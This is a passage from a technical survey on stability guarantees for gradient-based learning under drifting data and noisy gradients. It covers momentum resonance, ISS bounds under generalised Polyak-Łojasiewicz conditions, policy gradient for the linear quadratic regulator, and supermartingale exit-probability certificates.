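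*On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) gives a more pessimistic result. When β is 0.9, its general bound on the squared distance multiplies the starting term by 100 and the noise term by 10. The proof also requires the step size η to be at most μ(1 − β)²/(4L²), a hundredth of the value at β = 0. Since the lag from drift is inversely proportional to the step size, this restriction can make the guaranteed lag about a hundred times larger.

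Sahu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. After a sudden shift, old gradients keep pushing the model in an outdated direction for a number of updates proportional to κ/(1 − β). They conclude that this penalty is unavoidable, but the theorem covers only step sizes below a constant times (1 − β)²/L, so part of the penalty may come from the small steps. The straight-line example shows that momentum can track well without that restriction. Their experiments do support the warning about momentum. On drifting regression problems and a small neural network, momentum methods tracked worse with faster drift, stronger momentum and a higher condition number, while plain gradient descent was comparatively robust.

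### Parametric resonance

Momentum can also fail when the optimum does not move. In a second example from Madden and colleagues, a model has two parameters, and the loss has curvature L along one axis and μ along the other. These curvatures swap at every update. The standard heavy-ball method converges on either loss alone, but it diverges on the alternating sequence whenever κ is at least 6. With κ = 10, the distance to the optimum eventually grows by a factor of about 1.6 every two updates. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 1/L reaches the optimum in two updates.

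Plain gradient descent shrinks the same distance, D, under every permitted loss (see the derivation at the start of this section), so it also shrinks D under any sequence of them. Heavy-ball momentum converges on each fixed loss, but the measure that shrinks at every update generally depends on the loss. An update that shrinks the measure for one loss can increase the measure for another, and switching between losses can cause such increases repeatedly.

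Kirby Banman's 2021 thesis, *Strange springs in many dimensions*, connects this failure to parametric resonance, a known effect in physics. A child can drive a swing higher without an outside push by standing and crouching at the right moments, which changes the swing's properties in time with its motion. *Resonance in Weight Space* (Banman, Peet-Pare and colleagues, 2022) shows that changes in a model's inputs can have the same effect on momentum.

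They study linear regression under covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. The optimum is therefore fixed, and d is zero. The average gradient is B(k)(θ − θ*), where the matrix B(k) contains the curvatures and depends on the current inputs. For small step sizes, heavy-ball momentum approximately follows the equation

θ″ + ((1 − β)/√η)θ′ + B(t)(θ − θ*) = 0

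where θ′ and θ″ are the velocity and acceleration of the parameters. It describes a weight on a spring with friction (1 − β)/√η and stiffness B(t). If the inputs stop changing, the stiffness is constant and friction brings the weight to rest. If the stiffness changes in time with the weight's own swings, it can add energy faster than friction removes it. With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 2, one swing takes about 44 updates, so shifts on a timescale of tens of updates can be dangerous.

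When the inputs repeat with a fixed period, there is an exact test of the equation's stability. Solving the equation numerically over one period gives the matrix that maps the starting position and velocity to the final ones. If the largest eigenvalue of this matrix has magnitude above 1, almost any initial error grows exponentially, and Banman and colleagues prove that the learning algorithm then diverges as well. They do not prove the converse, because the gap between the equation and the algorithm could grow over time, so passing the test is evidence that the algorithm is stable but not proof.

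Their six experiments started with conditions close to the theory and gradually relaxed them:

- **Regular shifts:** The average input followed a sine wave while a two-parameter model trained for 10,000 updates. The settings that diverged closely matched the prediction.
- **Irregular shifts:** The average wandered randomly, with the same dominant frequency. The pattern of divergence was very similar, so resonance does not require exact repetition.
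- **Noisy gradients:** Using fewer examples per update weakened the resonance but did not remove it.
- **Sudden shifts:** The average jumped to a new random value at fixed intervals. Larger jumps and more input dimensions made the divergence worse.
- **Adam:** Some intervals between jumps gave worse results than others, but the parameters did not diverge.
- **A neural network:** A small network trained with momentum fitted worst when jumps came every 5 to 40 updates. Its loss stayed bounded, but the fit was extremely poor in the worst cases.

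All of the data were synthetic, so it is unclear how often real data vary at harmful frequencies. Exponential divergence appeared only in linear models. For a neural network, the evidence suggests a risk of serious performance loss, which could still matter for safety.

The friction term suggests two remedies. Lowering β from 0.95 to 0.85 triples the friction, and in Banman's repeated experiments this removed the resonance completely. Reducing the step size tenfold also roughly triples the friction, and it shrank the range of settings that diverged. Both changes can slow learning, and a smaller step size increases the lag if the optimum is also moving.

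### A momentum method with a stability proof

To rule out resonance, a proof needs one measure of distance that never grows, whichever loss comes next. Gibson, Acharya and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of gradient descent with second order dynamics*, provide one for a method related to Nesterov's, another well-known form of momentum. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The method keeps two sets of parameters, y and z, and computes the gradient at a weighted average of them, x:

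x(k) = b<sub>k</sub>z(k) + (1 − b<sub>k</sub>)y(k)

y(k+1) = x(k) − (m<sub>k</sub>/N<sub>k</sub>)∇f<sub>k</sub>(x(k))

z(k+1) = z(k) − (γ<sub>k</sub>/N<sub>k</sub>)∇f<sub>k</sub>(x(k))

The number N<sub>k</sub> is an upper bound on the curvature of the current loss, so steps become smaller when the loss becomes steeper. The settings b<sub>k</sub>, m<sub>k</sub> and γ<sub>k</sub> may also change over time, within limits. For one range of settings, Gibson and colleagues prove that the Lyapunov function

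V(k) = ‖z(k) − θ*‖² + ‖y(k) − z(k)‖²

never increases. The excess loss therefore falls to zero, and if the losses are strongly convex, V shrinks exponentially. The loss itself would not work as a Lyapunov function, because it can jump when the data change even if the parameters do not.

The theorem requires exact gradients and a single optimum shared by all the losses. Each loss must be convex and smooth, with a known bound on its curvature. An extension allows the optimum to jump a finite number of times, and the method converges to each new optimum in turn. Gibson and colleagues do not prove a bound for continuous drift or noisy gradients, both of which a deployed model is likely to face. They expect continuous drift to require an extra safeguard, such as projecting the parameters back into a fixed region.

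The proof also limits how much momentum can speed up learning. When b<sub>k</sub> = 1/γ<sub>k</sub> and m<sub>k</sub> = 1, setting γ<sub>k</sub> = 1 gives plain gradient descent. The simplest version of the result covers values of γ<sub>k</sub> up to 1.5. Nesterov's original method is much faster on a fixed loss, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because it lets γ<sub>k</sub> grow in proportion to the number of updates.

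A simulation shows why N<sub>k</sub> must be kept up to date. Halfway through, the curvature of a one-parameter loss rose fourfold. The step size, 1/L for the old loss, was then twice the largest stable step for the new one, and both plain gradient descent and Nesterov's method became unstable. Updating N<sub>k</sub> prevented the instability. A developer who measures curvature only before release could miss such a change.

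### What a regret bound leaves open

Much of the theory of learning from changing data bounds regret instead of distance. Dynamic regret compares the model with the best parameters at each moment:

Regret(T) = sum over all T updates of f<sub>k</sub>(θ(k)) − f<sub>k</sub>(θ*(k))

A distance bound implies a regret bound, because the extra loss at any update is at most (L/2)D(k)². In the running example with a single parameter and L = μ = 1, the distance bounds imply a regret of at most 3.22 over the first 20 updates. A regret bound implies a much weaker distance bound. A developer who knew only that regret is at most 3.22 could not rule out that all of it occurred in one update, with the model about 2.54 from the optimum, whereas the distance bound guarantees that the model is never more than 1 from it.

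Over longer runs, the gap between the average error and the largest error can grow without limit. Madden and colleagues give the sequence of errors 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The average never exceeds 1, but the largest error keeps rising and reaches 100 at update 5,050. The average may be the right measure for a recommender's total revenue, but with an insulin pump, one extreme error could matter more than thousands of good doses.

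Minimising regret can favour a more erratic path. Fahrbach and colleagues compared four step sizes on a regression problem whose optimum jumped every 100 updates. The largest step size produced the most erratic path but the lowest regret, because it caught up with the optimum fastest after each jump.

Some regret results use static regret, a weaker comparison with the best single set of parameters for the whole run. In another simulation, Gibson and colleagues moved the optimum from 0 to 5, then to −4 and back to 0. The best fixed parameter was near 0 for much of the run, far from most of the optima, so every method they tested had a lower average loss than that parameter. Adam and the related method Adagrad still adapted more slowly after each successive jump. Both used steps that shrank over time, a common requirement in proofs of low static regret.

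Gibson and colleagues also point out that many regret proofs assume that parameters and gradients stay bounded. Such a proof cannot be evidence that they do. An algorithm can make the assumption true by projecting its parameters into a bounded region, but the safety guarantee then comes from the projection.

*Inexact Online Proximal-gradient Method for Time-varying Convex Optimization* (Ajalloeian, Simonetto and Dall'Anese, 2019) bounds the distance to the optimum for strongly convex losses. For other convex losses, it bounds dynamic regret instead, assuming that the parameters stay within a bounded region. Without strong convexity, the loss can have flat directions, in which parameters can be far from a chosen optimum with almost no extra loss, so regret may describe performance better than distance does.

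## Extending the bound to non-convex losses and policy learning

The tracking bound in the previous section requires a loss that curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, and few learned policies have one. Gradient descent can still be robust to errors under the weaker condition that the loss slopes steeply enough wherever it is well above its minimum. The guarantee then bounds the excess loss, G(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ*), instead of the distance to θ*.

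### Sontag's analysis of perturbed gradient flows

Sontag (2021), in *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows*, studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With a gradient error e, the parameters move at velocity −η(∇f + e), and the excess loss changes at a rate of at most

−(η/2)‖∇f‖² + (η/2)‖e‖²

The excess loss therefore falls whenever the gradient is longer than the error. Nothing in this calculation requires convexity.

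Sontag adds two conditions to obtain input-to-state stability (ISS). The excess loss must be zero only at θ* and grow without limit as the parameters approach infinity or the edge of the permitted region, and so must the length of the gradient. For any size of error, there is then a level of loss above which the gradient is longer than the error, so the loss falls. The edge matters in control problems because some controller settings make the machine unstable, and a loss that grows without limit near those settings acts as a barrier.

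Sontag also proved ISS for steepest descent, which searches along the estimated downhill direction for the step with the lowest loss. If the gradient error is at most half as long as the true gradient, each update lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(18L). A larger error can stall the method but cannot raise the loss, because a step of zero is always available. This protection requires exact measurements of the loss, which are not available to a deployed model with noisy feedback.

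### The theorem for gradient descent

Calculating the gain requires a formula for how long the gradient must be at each level of loss. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition supplies one. It requires that, for some positive μ,

‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2μG(θ)

Every strongly convex loss meets this condition, and so do some non-convex ones. For example, θ² + 3 sin²θ curves downwards in places, but its slope is zero only at the minimum. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) emphasizes that the condition often fails globally while weaker versions hold. *Smooth globally PLI functions are nonlinear least-squares* (2026) explains that the global failure typically occurs because the gradient stays bounded while the loss keeps growing.

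Cui and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on gradient descent, therefore use a generalised PL condition:

‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ α(G(θ))

Here α can be any continuous, strictly increasing function that is zero at zero. It may level off. Their theorem covers the update θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η(k)(∇f(θ(k)) + e(k)) under four assumptions:

- The loss has a single minimiser, θ*, and is coercive, which means that it grows without limit towards infinity and towards the edge of the permitted region. The region itself must be open and have the same basic shape as the whole space, without holes.
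- The gradient is smooth on every set of parameters whose loss is below a given level. The smoothness constant L may be larger for higher levels.
- The generalised PL condition holds throughout the region.
- The step size stays above some positive minimum and never exceeds 1/L for the current level of loss.

Gradient descent is then small-disturbance ISS. If no error is longer than e, and 2e is below the upper limit of α, the parameters end up where

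f(θ) − f(θ*) ≤ α⁻¹(2e)

The inverse function α⁻¹ converts a gradient length back into an excess loss.

The proof first shows that an update whose error is at most half of α(G) initially decreases the loss. Along the update direction, the initial rate of change of the loss is at most −½‖∇f‖² + ½‖e‖², which is no more than −(3/8)α(G)².

The next step shows that the update stays in the region where L applies. Suppose the path returned to its starting loss before the step size reached 1/L. Smoothness limits how fast the slope can change, so the loss at that point would still be below the starting loss, a contradiction. A local smoothness constant is therefore enough.

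With the whole step inside the region, smoothness gives

G(k+1) ≤ G(k) − (η/2)α(G(k))² + (η/2)‖e(k)‖² ≤ G(k) − (3η/8)α(G(k))²

The excess loss thus falls at every update until it reaches α⁻¹(2e), which makes it a Lyapunov function for small-disturbance ISS.

Under the ordinary PL condition, α(G) = √(2μG) and the final excess loss is at most 2e²/μ. With μ = 1 and e = 0.05, as in the previous section's example, this bound is 0.005. If the loss is also strongly convex, the parameters are then within 0.1 of the optimum, twice the distance the earlier derivation gives for the same error.

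The theorem assumes that the loss does not change, but drift is easy to add under the ordinary PL condition. If a change in the data can raise the excess loss by at most δ between updates, the same inequality gives a lasting bound of e²/(2μ) + δ/(ημ), which has the same form as the tracking bound. Sontag also points to work in which Jorge Poveda and Miroslav Krstić prove an ISS property with respect to how fast the loss changes.

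### How the growth of α determines the guarantee

The behaviour of α far from the optimum decides which kind of stability the proof delivers.

| Behaviour of α | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to √G (ordinary PL) | ISS with geometric convergence | (μ/2)θ² |
| Grows without limit | ISS | θ⁴/4 |
| Increases but levels off | Small-disturbance ISS | Continuous-time linear quadratic regulator, explained below |
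| Positive away from zero, but may fall | Integral ISS | log(1 + θ²) |

The loss θ⁴/4 is too flat near its minimum to satisfy the ordinary PL condition, but its gradient has length (4G)<sup>3/4</sup>, which grows without limit. Gradient descent is therefore ISS, although small errors can have large effects. A constant error of 0.05 in the gradient displaces the parameter by about 0.37, compared with 0.05 for a quadratic loss with μ = 1. This example also shows why the permitted step size depends on the current loss. At θ = 10 the curvature is 300, so the step size can be at most 1/300. A step size of 0.1 would send the parameter to −90.

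The slope of log(1 + θ²) peaks at 1 and then falls toward zero as θ grows. If the parameter starts beyond about 20, a constant outward error of 0.1 exceeds the gradient, and the parameter never returns. A smaller error has the same effect from a more distant start, so no positive threshold on the error prevents this for every start, and the guarantee weakens to integral ISS.

### A gradient that levels off

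For a worked case of small-disturbance ISS, take

α(G) = √(G/(G + 1))

Near the optimum, α(G) behaves like √G, as in the ordinary PL condition, but it never exceeds 1. Solving α(G) = 2e gives a guaranteed excess loss of 4e²/(1 − 4e²).

| Largest gradient error, e | Guaranteed excess loss | The same, with 1.5e in place of 2e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 4.26 | 0.84 |
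| 0.49 | 24.3 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | None | 1.29 |

Increasing the error from 0.3 to 0.45 makes the bound on excess loss more than seven times as large, and at 0.5 there is no guarantee.

Part of this collapse comes from the proof's factor of 2. That factor leaves a margin that makes the loss fall quickly, but the proof works with any factor above 1. With a factor of 1.5 (last column), the guarantee lasts until the error reaches 0.67, but the guaranteed decrease is slower. The guarantee cannot extend to errors of 1 or more, because such an error could cancel the entire gradient that α guarantees.

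Recovery from a bad start can also be slow. Cui and colleagues derive a geometric rate for this family of functions, but the rate worsens as the starting loss rises. With a step size of 0.1 and small enough errors, halving the excess loss takes at most 37 updates from a start of 1 and at most about 1,870 from a start of 100. The second bound is of little use to a developer whose window is 134 updates long.

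When the error is too large for the small-disturbance theorem to give a guarantee, a short window still limits how much the loss can rise. As long as the smoothness constant holds and the step size is at most 1/L, each update can raise the loss by at most ηe²/2, whatever α is. With η = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the loss can rise by at most 0.25 over 20 updates and about 1.7 over 134.

### Policy learning for the linear quadratic regulator

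The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard control problem that Rudolf Kalman introduced. A machine's state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where u is the control signal. The policy is u = −Kx, and the task is to find the matrix K with the lowest total cost, which penalises both large states and large control signals. Engineers who know A and B can calculate the best K directly, so LQR is a useful benchmark for learning methods. A learner that doesn't know A and B can run trials to estimate the gradient of the cost with respect to K, then update K by gradient descent. This is a simple case of policy gradient, a family of reinforcement-learning methods.

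The one-dimensional case with A = B = 1 and equal penalties shows where the difficulty lies. The machine is stable only for K above 1, and the cost and its slope are

f(K) = (K² + 1)/(2(K − 1))

f′(K) = ½ − 1/(K − 1)²

The best policy is K = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Near K = 1 the slope of the loss is very steep, which keeps the learner away from unstable policies. Above the best K, the loss keeps rising, but its slope never reaches ½. With small steps, a persistent error of 0.4 that pushes K upwards makes it settle at about 4.2, and an error of 0.49 makes it settle at 11. An error of 0.5 makes K grow without limit.

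Sontag's 2021 paper stated that the LQR gradient has a lower bound that grows without limit, which would make policy gradient fully ISS. Cui and colleagues, with Sontag among them, corrected this in their 2023 paper on gradient flows, using the one-dimensional example above. Earlier work had established the PL condition only for policies below a given cost, which is enough for integral ISS alone. They proved the generalised condition for all stabilising policies, with

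α(G) = G/(b₁G + b₂)

This function levels off at 1/b₁, so policy gradient for continuous-time LQR is small-disturbance ISS. The result depends on whether time is continuous or discrete. *Smooth globally PLI functions are nonlinear least-squares* notes that discrete-time LQR does satisfy the ordinary PL condition globally.

The guarantee is conservative even in one dimension. There, α(G) = G/(2G + 0.71), which approaches ½ as G grows, so the theorem covers errors below 0.25, half the true limit. For an error of 0.2, it guarantees an excess cost of at most 1.41, but with small steps the worst constant error of that size produces only about 0.05. The constants b₁ and b₂ depend on the machine and its optimal policy, so a learner without a model of the machine cannot calculate its own threshold.

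The step-size condition is even stricter. The set of policies whose cost is no higher than at K = 101 extends down to K = 1.02, where the curvature is 250,000, so the theorem allows a step size of at most 0.000004. The curvature between K = 101 and the optimum is below 1, so much larger steps would work there if the errors were small.

Natural gradient descent compensates for the weak slope by rescaling the gradient according to how the policy affects the machine's state. At K = 101, the ordinary gradient is about 0.5 and the natural gradient about 100. With a step size of 0.01 and no errors, ordinary gradient descent takes about 20,000 updates to reach the optimum, while natural gradient descent brings K down to about 2.6 in 500 updates. Cui and colleagues prove small-disturbance ISS for natural gradient descent and for the Gauss-Newton method, which also adjusts for curvature.

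They tested all three methods on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart weighed 1 kg and the pole 0.1 kg, and the step size was 0.01. Each component of the gradient error was a sum of 100 sine waves with random frequencies, multiplied by a noise level σ. At σ = 1, ordinary gradient descent approached the optimum after about 15,000 updates and stayed near it. The other two methods did so after about 500. At σ = 20, all three produced policies that could no longer stabilise the system, and the runs stopped.

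These results are consistent with a threshold, but two noise levels cannot show where it lies or how close the theorem comes to it. The failure at σ = 20 also illustrates that the barrier of rising cost protects the learner only when errors and steps are small enough, since a single large update can jump over it.

### Inexact inner loops and persistent bias

Some learners solve one optimisation problem inside another. In *Input-to-State Stability of a Bilevel Proximal Gradient Descent Algorithm*, Cunis and Kolmanovsky (2022) study a case where an outer loop adjusts a system's design and an inner loop plans how to control it. An earlier application optimised the wing shape of a supersonic aircraft, subject to the constraint that the aircraft could follow a landing path. Solving the inner problem fully for every design requires a lot of computation, so the algorithm runs only a fixed number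 of inner iterations before each outer update.

Each loop then disturbs the other. An unfinished plan causes an error in the outer gradient, and a design change moves the optimum of the inner problem. Cunis and Kolmanovsky prove that each loop is ISS and combine the results with a small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability if disturbances shrink each time they pass through both loops. More inner iterations reduce the effect of a design change on the plan. For example, if a disturbance would grow fivefold per circuit without inner iterations and each iteration multiplies it by 0.8, seven iterations leave a factor of 1.05. Eight reduce it to 0.84, which is below 1 and so satisfies the theorem's condition.

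The theorem shows that a sufficient number of iterations exists but does not give its value. It assumes a linear system, a quadratic cost, convex penalties and bounded sets of designs and plans. It also assumes that the outer algorithm stops moving only at a global minimum. Cunis and Kolmanovsky call the general conditions for this an open question and verify the assumption for a special case where the outer problem is convex.

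In *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations*, Paul, Shenoy and Mahindrakar (2026) consider updates with both random noise and a bias that never fades. The bias can come from malicious participants in distributed training, or from estimating a gradient by comparing noisy measurements of the loss. They prove that for any chosen distance from the optimum, if the bias is small enough, the parameters eventually stay within that distance with probability 1.

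For gradient descent, Paul and colleagues assume the ordinary PL condition, a global smoothness constant and an excess loss that grows in proportion to the squared distance from a unique optimum. The noise must have zero mean and bounded variance. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Earlier results usually also required the bias to fade.

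In their simulations, the learner estimated the gradient from the loss at two points, one on each side of the current parameters, at a distance set by λ. A large λ approximates the slope poorly, while a small λ magnifies the measurement noise. After 100,000 updates, the excess loss was 0.032 for λ = 1, 0.020 for λ = 0.1 and 0.026 for λ = 0.05. For λ = 0.0005 it was 73.5, far above its starting value of about 3. The loss in this test, θ₁² + θ₂² + sin θ₂, is strongly convex, so the experiment provides little evidence about non-convex problems.

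This result is not a bounded-horizon guarantee, because it gives neither a time by which the parameters will be close to the optimum nor a limit on how far they may stray before then. Paul and colleagues leave that analysis to future work. The shrinking steps would also leave the model far behind a moving optimum. The step size η had fallen to 0.00001 by the end of the simulation. With μ = 1 and a drift d of 0.01 per update, that gives a lag, d/(ημ), of 1,000.

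### What a neural policy would have to satisfy

A developer would need a coercive loss with a single minimiser, a known function α, a smoothness constant for every level of loss the model might reach, and a limit on the gradient error to apply the gradient-descent theorem to a neural policy. Even very small policies can fail these assumptions. Logistic regression, a basic classifier, meets the generalised PL condition, and *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses this to extend the approach to random noise.

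Bounded rewards can make it hard for a policy to recover from poor performance. Suppose a policy like Cursor's Tab shows a suggestion with probability s = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and the user would accept it half the time. Under the simplified reward described earlier, the average reward is 0.25s. No finite θ reaches the best value, s = 1, so the loss has no minimiser. It is not coercive either, because the reward never falls below zero. At θ = −5, the policy almost never shows the suggestion and loses nearly all the available reward, but the gradient is only 0.0017, so a gradient error of 0.002 is enough to prevent it from recovering.

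Penalising large parameters can fix this example. Adding 0.005θ² to the loss gives it a single minimiser and a gradient that grows without limit, so gradient descent becomes ISS. At the new optimum, the policy shows the suggestion about 90% of the time instead of always, so the guarantee applies to a slightly worse policy.

Multiple layers cause a different problem. Consider a policy that multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. If the ideal product is 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². When both weights are zero, the gradient is zero although the loss is ½, so no valid α exists. The minimisers form a curve, ab = 1, that runs to infinity, so the loss is not coercive. Adding a small penalty on the weights leaves the stationary point at zero and creates two separate minima. *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow* (2023) finds the same kind of problem in linear networks with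 one hidden layer. With the extra weights, the system is no longer ISS over the whole space, though a well-chosen starting point may avoid the problem.

A local guarantee is still possible for the two-weight policy. Suppose it starts at a = b = 1. Wherever both weights are positive and the loss is at most 0.125, the product ab is at least 0.5 and the PL condition holds with μ = 1. Gradient errors of up to 0.25 then cannot raise the loss above 0.125, as long as the step size is at most 1/L.

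However, the errors can push the weights along the curve of minimisers, raising a and lowering b while the output stays the same. The curvature there is a² + b², so it increases as the weights move apart. With a step size of 0.1, the theorem allows a curvature of at most 10, and errors of 0.25 can raise the curvature to that limit in about 90 updates. The guarantee would cover the 16 updates that Tab could make in a day, but not the 134 that Composer could make between reviews held every four weeks.

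## Giving the guarantee a probability

The bounds so far assume that the gradient error never exceeds e. Errors from random samples of data often have no known maximum, so a developer can only estimate how likely each size is. The guarantee then becomes *stochastic finite-time stability*, which means that a state that starts within r of the target stays within R for T updates with probability at least 1 − δ. The number δ is the accepted chance of failure over the whole window.

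### Why worst-case limits suit random errors badly

If the gradient noise in the earlier one-parameter model (μ = 1, η = 0.1) is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, it will eventually exceed any limit e. A limit of three standard deviations, e = 1.5, covers 99.7% of updates, but the noise has about a 30% chance of exceeding it at least once in 134 updates.

The limit also makes the bound very loose. With e = 1.5, the lasting bound on the distance to a fixed optimum is 1.5, but the typical distance is only about 0.11 because random errors mostly cancel.

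An unlimited horizon also rules out a useful guarantee for some systems, because they will eventually fail with probability 1. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, give the example of a robot that is stable only near its target and receives Gaussian noise, which will eventually push it out of the stable region. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) makes a similar point about any system with a constant risk of failure at every step. At a risk of 0.1% per update, the chance of failure is about 13% over 134 updates and over 99% over 5,000.

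### Deriving the exit probability

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose average next value, given its history, is never higher than its present value. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares it to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game. If a supermartingale V is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches a level λ is at most V(0)/λ. A gambler who starts with £10 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £100. *Reachability Verification for Stochastic Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) calls this result Doob's supermartingale inequality. Kushner points out that no tighter bound is possible without more information, since a gambler who stakes the whole £10 on a fair bet for £100 has exactly a 10% chance of reaching it.

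A Lyapunov function V for a model that learns from noisy data is usually not a supermartingale. V is zero at the optimum, so any noise there raises it. Steinhardt and Tedrake therefore let V rise by up to c per step on average and call such a function a "c-martingale".

To derive the bound, suppose that training stops as soon as V reaches λ. Each update before that point raises the average of V by at most c, and V stays constant afterwards. After T updates, the average is therefore at most V(0) + cT. Let p be the chance that training has stopped by then. V is at least λ in the stopped runs and at least zero in the others, so its average is at least pλ. It follows that

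p ≤ (V(0) + cT)/λ

This covers the whole window, including runs that leave the permitted set and later return.

With V(0) = 0.1, c = 0.001 and λ = 1, the bound is 11.6% after 16 updates, 20% after 100 and 23.4% after 134. After 900 updates it reaches 100% and is vacuous.

These numbers could describe a model that moves in a direction where the loss is flat. Let V be the squared distance from the version that passed the safety tests. If the gradient noise has variance σ², each update raises V by η²σ² on average, which is 0.001 for η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.1. The model starts at a distance of about 0.32 from the tested version and must stay within a distance of 1. For Gaussian noise, the true chance that it leaves this range is about 3% within 100 updates and 60% within 900, so the bound is far too high for the shorter window.

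### Using contraction and steeper functions

If the loss curves upwards, the updates also pull the model back. Suppose that the average next value of V is at most ρV + c, with ρ below 1. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, give a sharper bound, based on Kushner's work. For λ = 1 and ρ at most 1 − c, it is

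p ≤ 1 − (1 − V(0))(1 − c)<sup>T</sup>

In the example, this requires V to shrink by at least 0.1% per update before the noise is added. The bound falls from 20% to 18.6% at 100 updates, and at 900 it is 63.4% instead of vacuous. The gain is modest because ρ does not appear in the formula, so a model with μ = 1 (ρ = 0.81) gets the same bound as one with ρ = 0.999.

The same formula covers drift. If V is the squared distance to an optimum that moves by 0.01 per update, and μ = 1, the average next value of V is at most 0.9V + 0.002, and the bound at 100 updates is 26.3%.

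When a system contracts, a steeper Lyapunov function can give a tighter bound. Kushner, in *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, shows that if a power V<sup>n</sup> also never rises on average, the bound improves from V(0)/λ to (V(0)/λ)<sup>n</sup>. If V(0)/λ = 0.1, using the third power lowers the bound from 10% to 0.1%. There is usually a limit to how large n can be, because higher powers give more weight to rare large errors, and a high enough power of V rises on average.

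The table applies the idea to the model with μ = 1 and no drift. D is the distance to the optimum, the noise is Gaussian, and the starting point, noise variance and limit are the same as before. For the last two functions, c is the largest average rise anywhere in the permitted set.

| Function V | What the bound uses | 100 updates | 900 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| D² | Noise variance | 20% | Vacuous |
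| D² | Noise variance and some contraction | 18.6% | 63.4% |
| D⁴ | Exact contraction and Gaussian noise | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| e<sup>50D²</sup> − 1 | Exact contraction and Gaussian noise | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> |

An exit is almost impossible, because the limit is nearly 14 standard deviations from the optimum. The bounds based on D² do not reflect this.

The tiny probabilities depend on large errors being as rare as a Gaussian distribution implies. If they are more common, the average of the exponential function can be infinite, and the last row no longer applies. Steinhardt and Tedrake note that even with Gaussian noise, adding a cubic term to the exponent would make the average infinite. A developer who knows only the variance must use the weaker bounds. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* uses an intermediate option, Freedman's inequality, which combines the variance with a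 limit on how far the quantity can jump in one step.

### Finding a certificate by computer

For a nonlinear system, the difficult part is to find a function V and prove that its average rise is at most c everywhere in the permitted set. Steinhardt and Tedrake search among functions of the form

V(x) = exp(½x<sup>T</sup>Sx) − 1

where the matrix S sets how steeply V rises in each direction. They replace the condition on V with stricter inequalities between polynomials. A computer then tries to write each polynomial that must be non-negative as a sum of squares, which proves that it can never be negative. The search starts with a matrix S that works for a linear approximation near the target, then rescales it until the inequalities hold for the nonlinear system.

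Their first test was a controlled pendulum balanced upright, with random disturbances every hundredth of a second. Failure meant tilting more than 30 degrees within an hour, or 360,000 steps. For a fairly large set of starting states, the method certified a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. V is about 30 million at the edge of the certified region, so even 360,000 small rises use up little of the margin. The lowest failure probabilities, estimated from the linear approximation, were near 10<sup>−10</sup>. Steinhardt and Tedrake argue that the gap between the certified and estimated probabilities matters little in practice, because the set of starting states certified to have, say, a 99% chance of success is nearly as large as the true set.

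The result was less reassuring for a wheel with spokes and no rim, which rolls down a slope whose angle varies randomly and fails if it stops. Steinhardt and Tedrake certified that its chance of failure stays below 50% for 12,647 impacts, while an earlier calculation on a grid of states gave an average time to failure of 643,600 impacts. The figure of 12,647 also relied on a linear approximation of the noise. When they kept the noise nonlinear, the certified time fell to 50 impacts.

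Santoyo and colleagues search for polynomials instead of exponentials and allow for contraction. They tested a two-variable population model over just two steps, at three noise levels. The certified failure probabilities were 6.9%, 34.2% and 57.4%, while simulations gave 0.6%, 5.1% and 11.8%. Their method can also adjust a controller until the bound meets a target. For one nonlinear system, this reduced the certified failure probability from 86% to 10%.

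*Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) calls Steinhardt and Tedrake's bounds impressive but notes that they cover only finite horizons. A finite horizon is enough for a model with scheduled reviews, so the number of state variables is a more serious limit. For a heating system with seven rooms, each check took about 17 seconds, compared with an estimated six to seven hours for an earlier grid method. But the largest problem that Steinhardt and Tedrake mention solving has ten dimensions, and most neural networks have far more parameters than that.

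### Noise-to-state stability

Noise-to-state stability (NSS) is the random counterpart of input-to-state stability. For any chosen δ, a system with this property satisfies, at each time t and with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(t) ≤ β(V(0), t) + γ(size of the noise covariance)

The covariance describes how strong the noise is in each direction. As before, β decays over time and γ is a gain, but both may grow as δ gets smaller. Small-covariance NSS requires this guarantee to hold only while the covariance stays below a threshold.

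*Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* proves the property for gradient flow with continuous random noise. If v is the total variance of the noise per unit of time, the average excess loss changes at a rate of at most

−α(G)² + ½Lv

Here α is the function from the generalised Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition in the previous section, and G is the excess loss. The noise term arises because, on a bowl-shaped loss surface, a random step up the slope raises the loss more than an equal step down lowers it. How α grows determines whether the system has full, small-covariance or integral NSS, as it did for the three kinds of ISS. If α levels off at 1, for example, the proof covers only noise with v below 2/L.

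The resulting limits can be wide. The proof multiplies the lasting level of excess loss by 2/δ, so if that level is 0.01, a 99% guarantee allows an excess loss of about 2.

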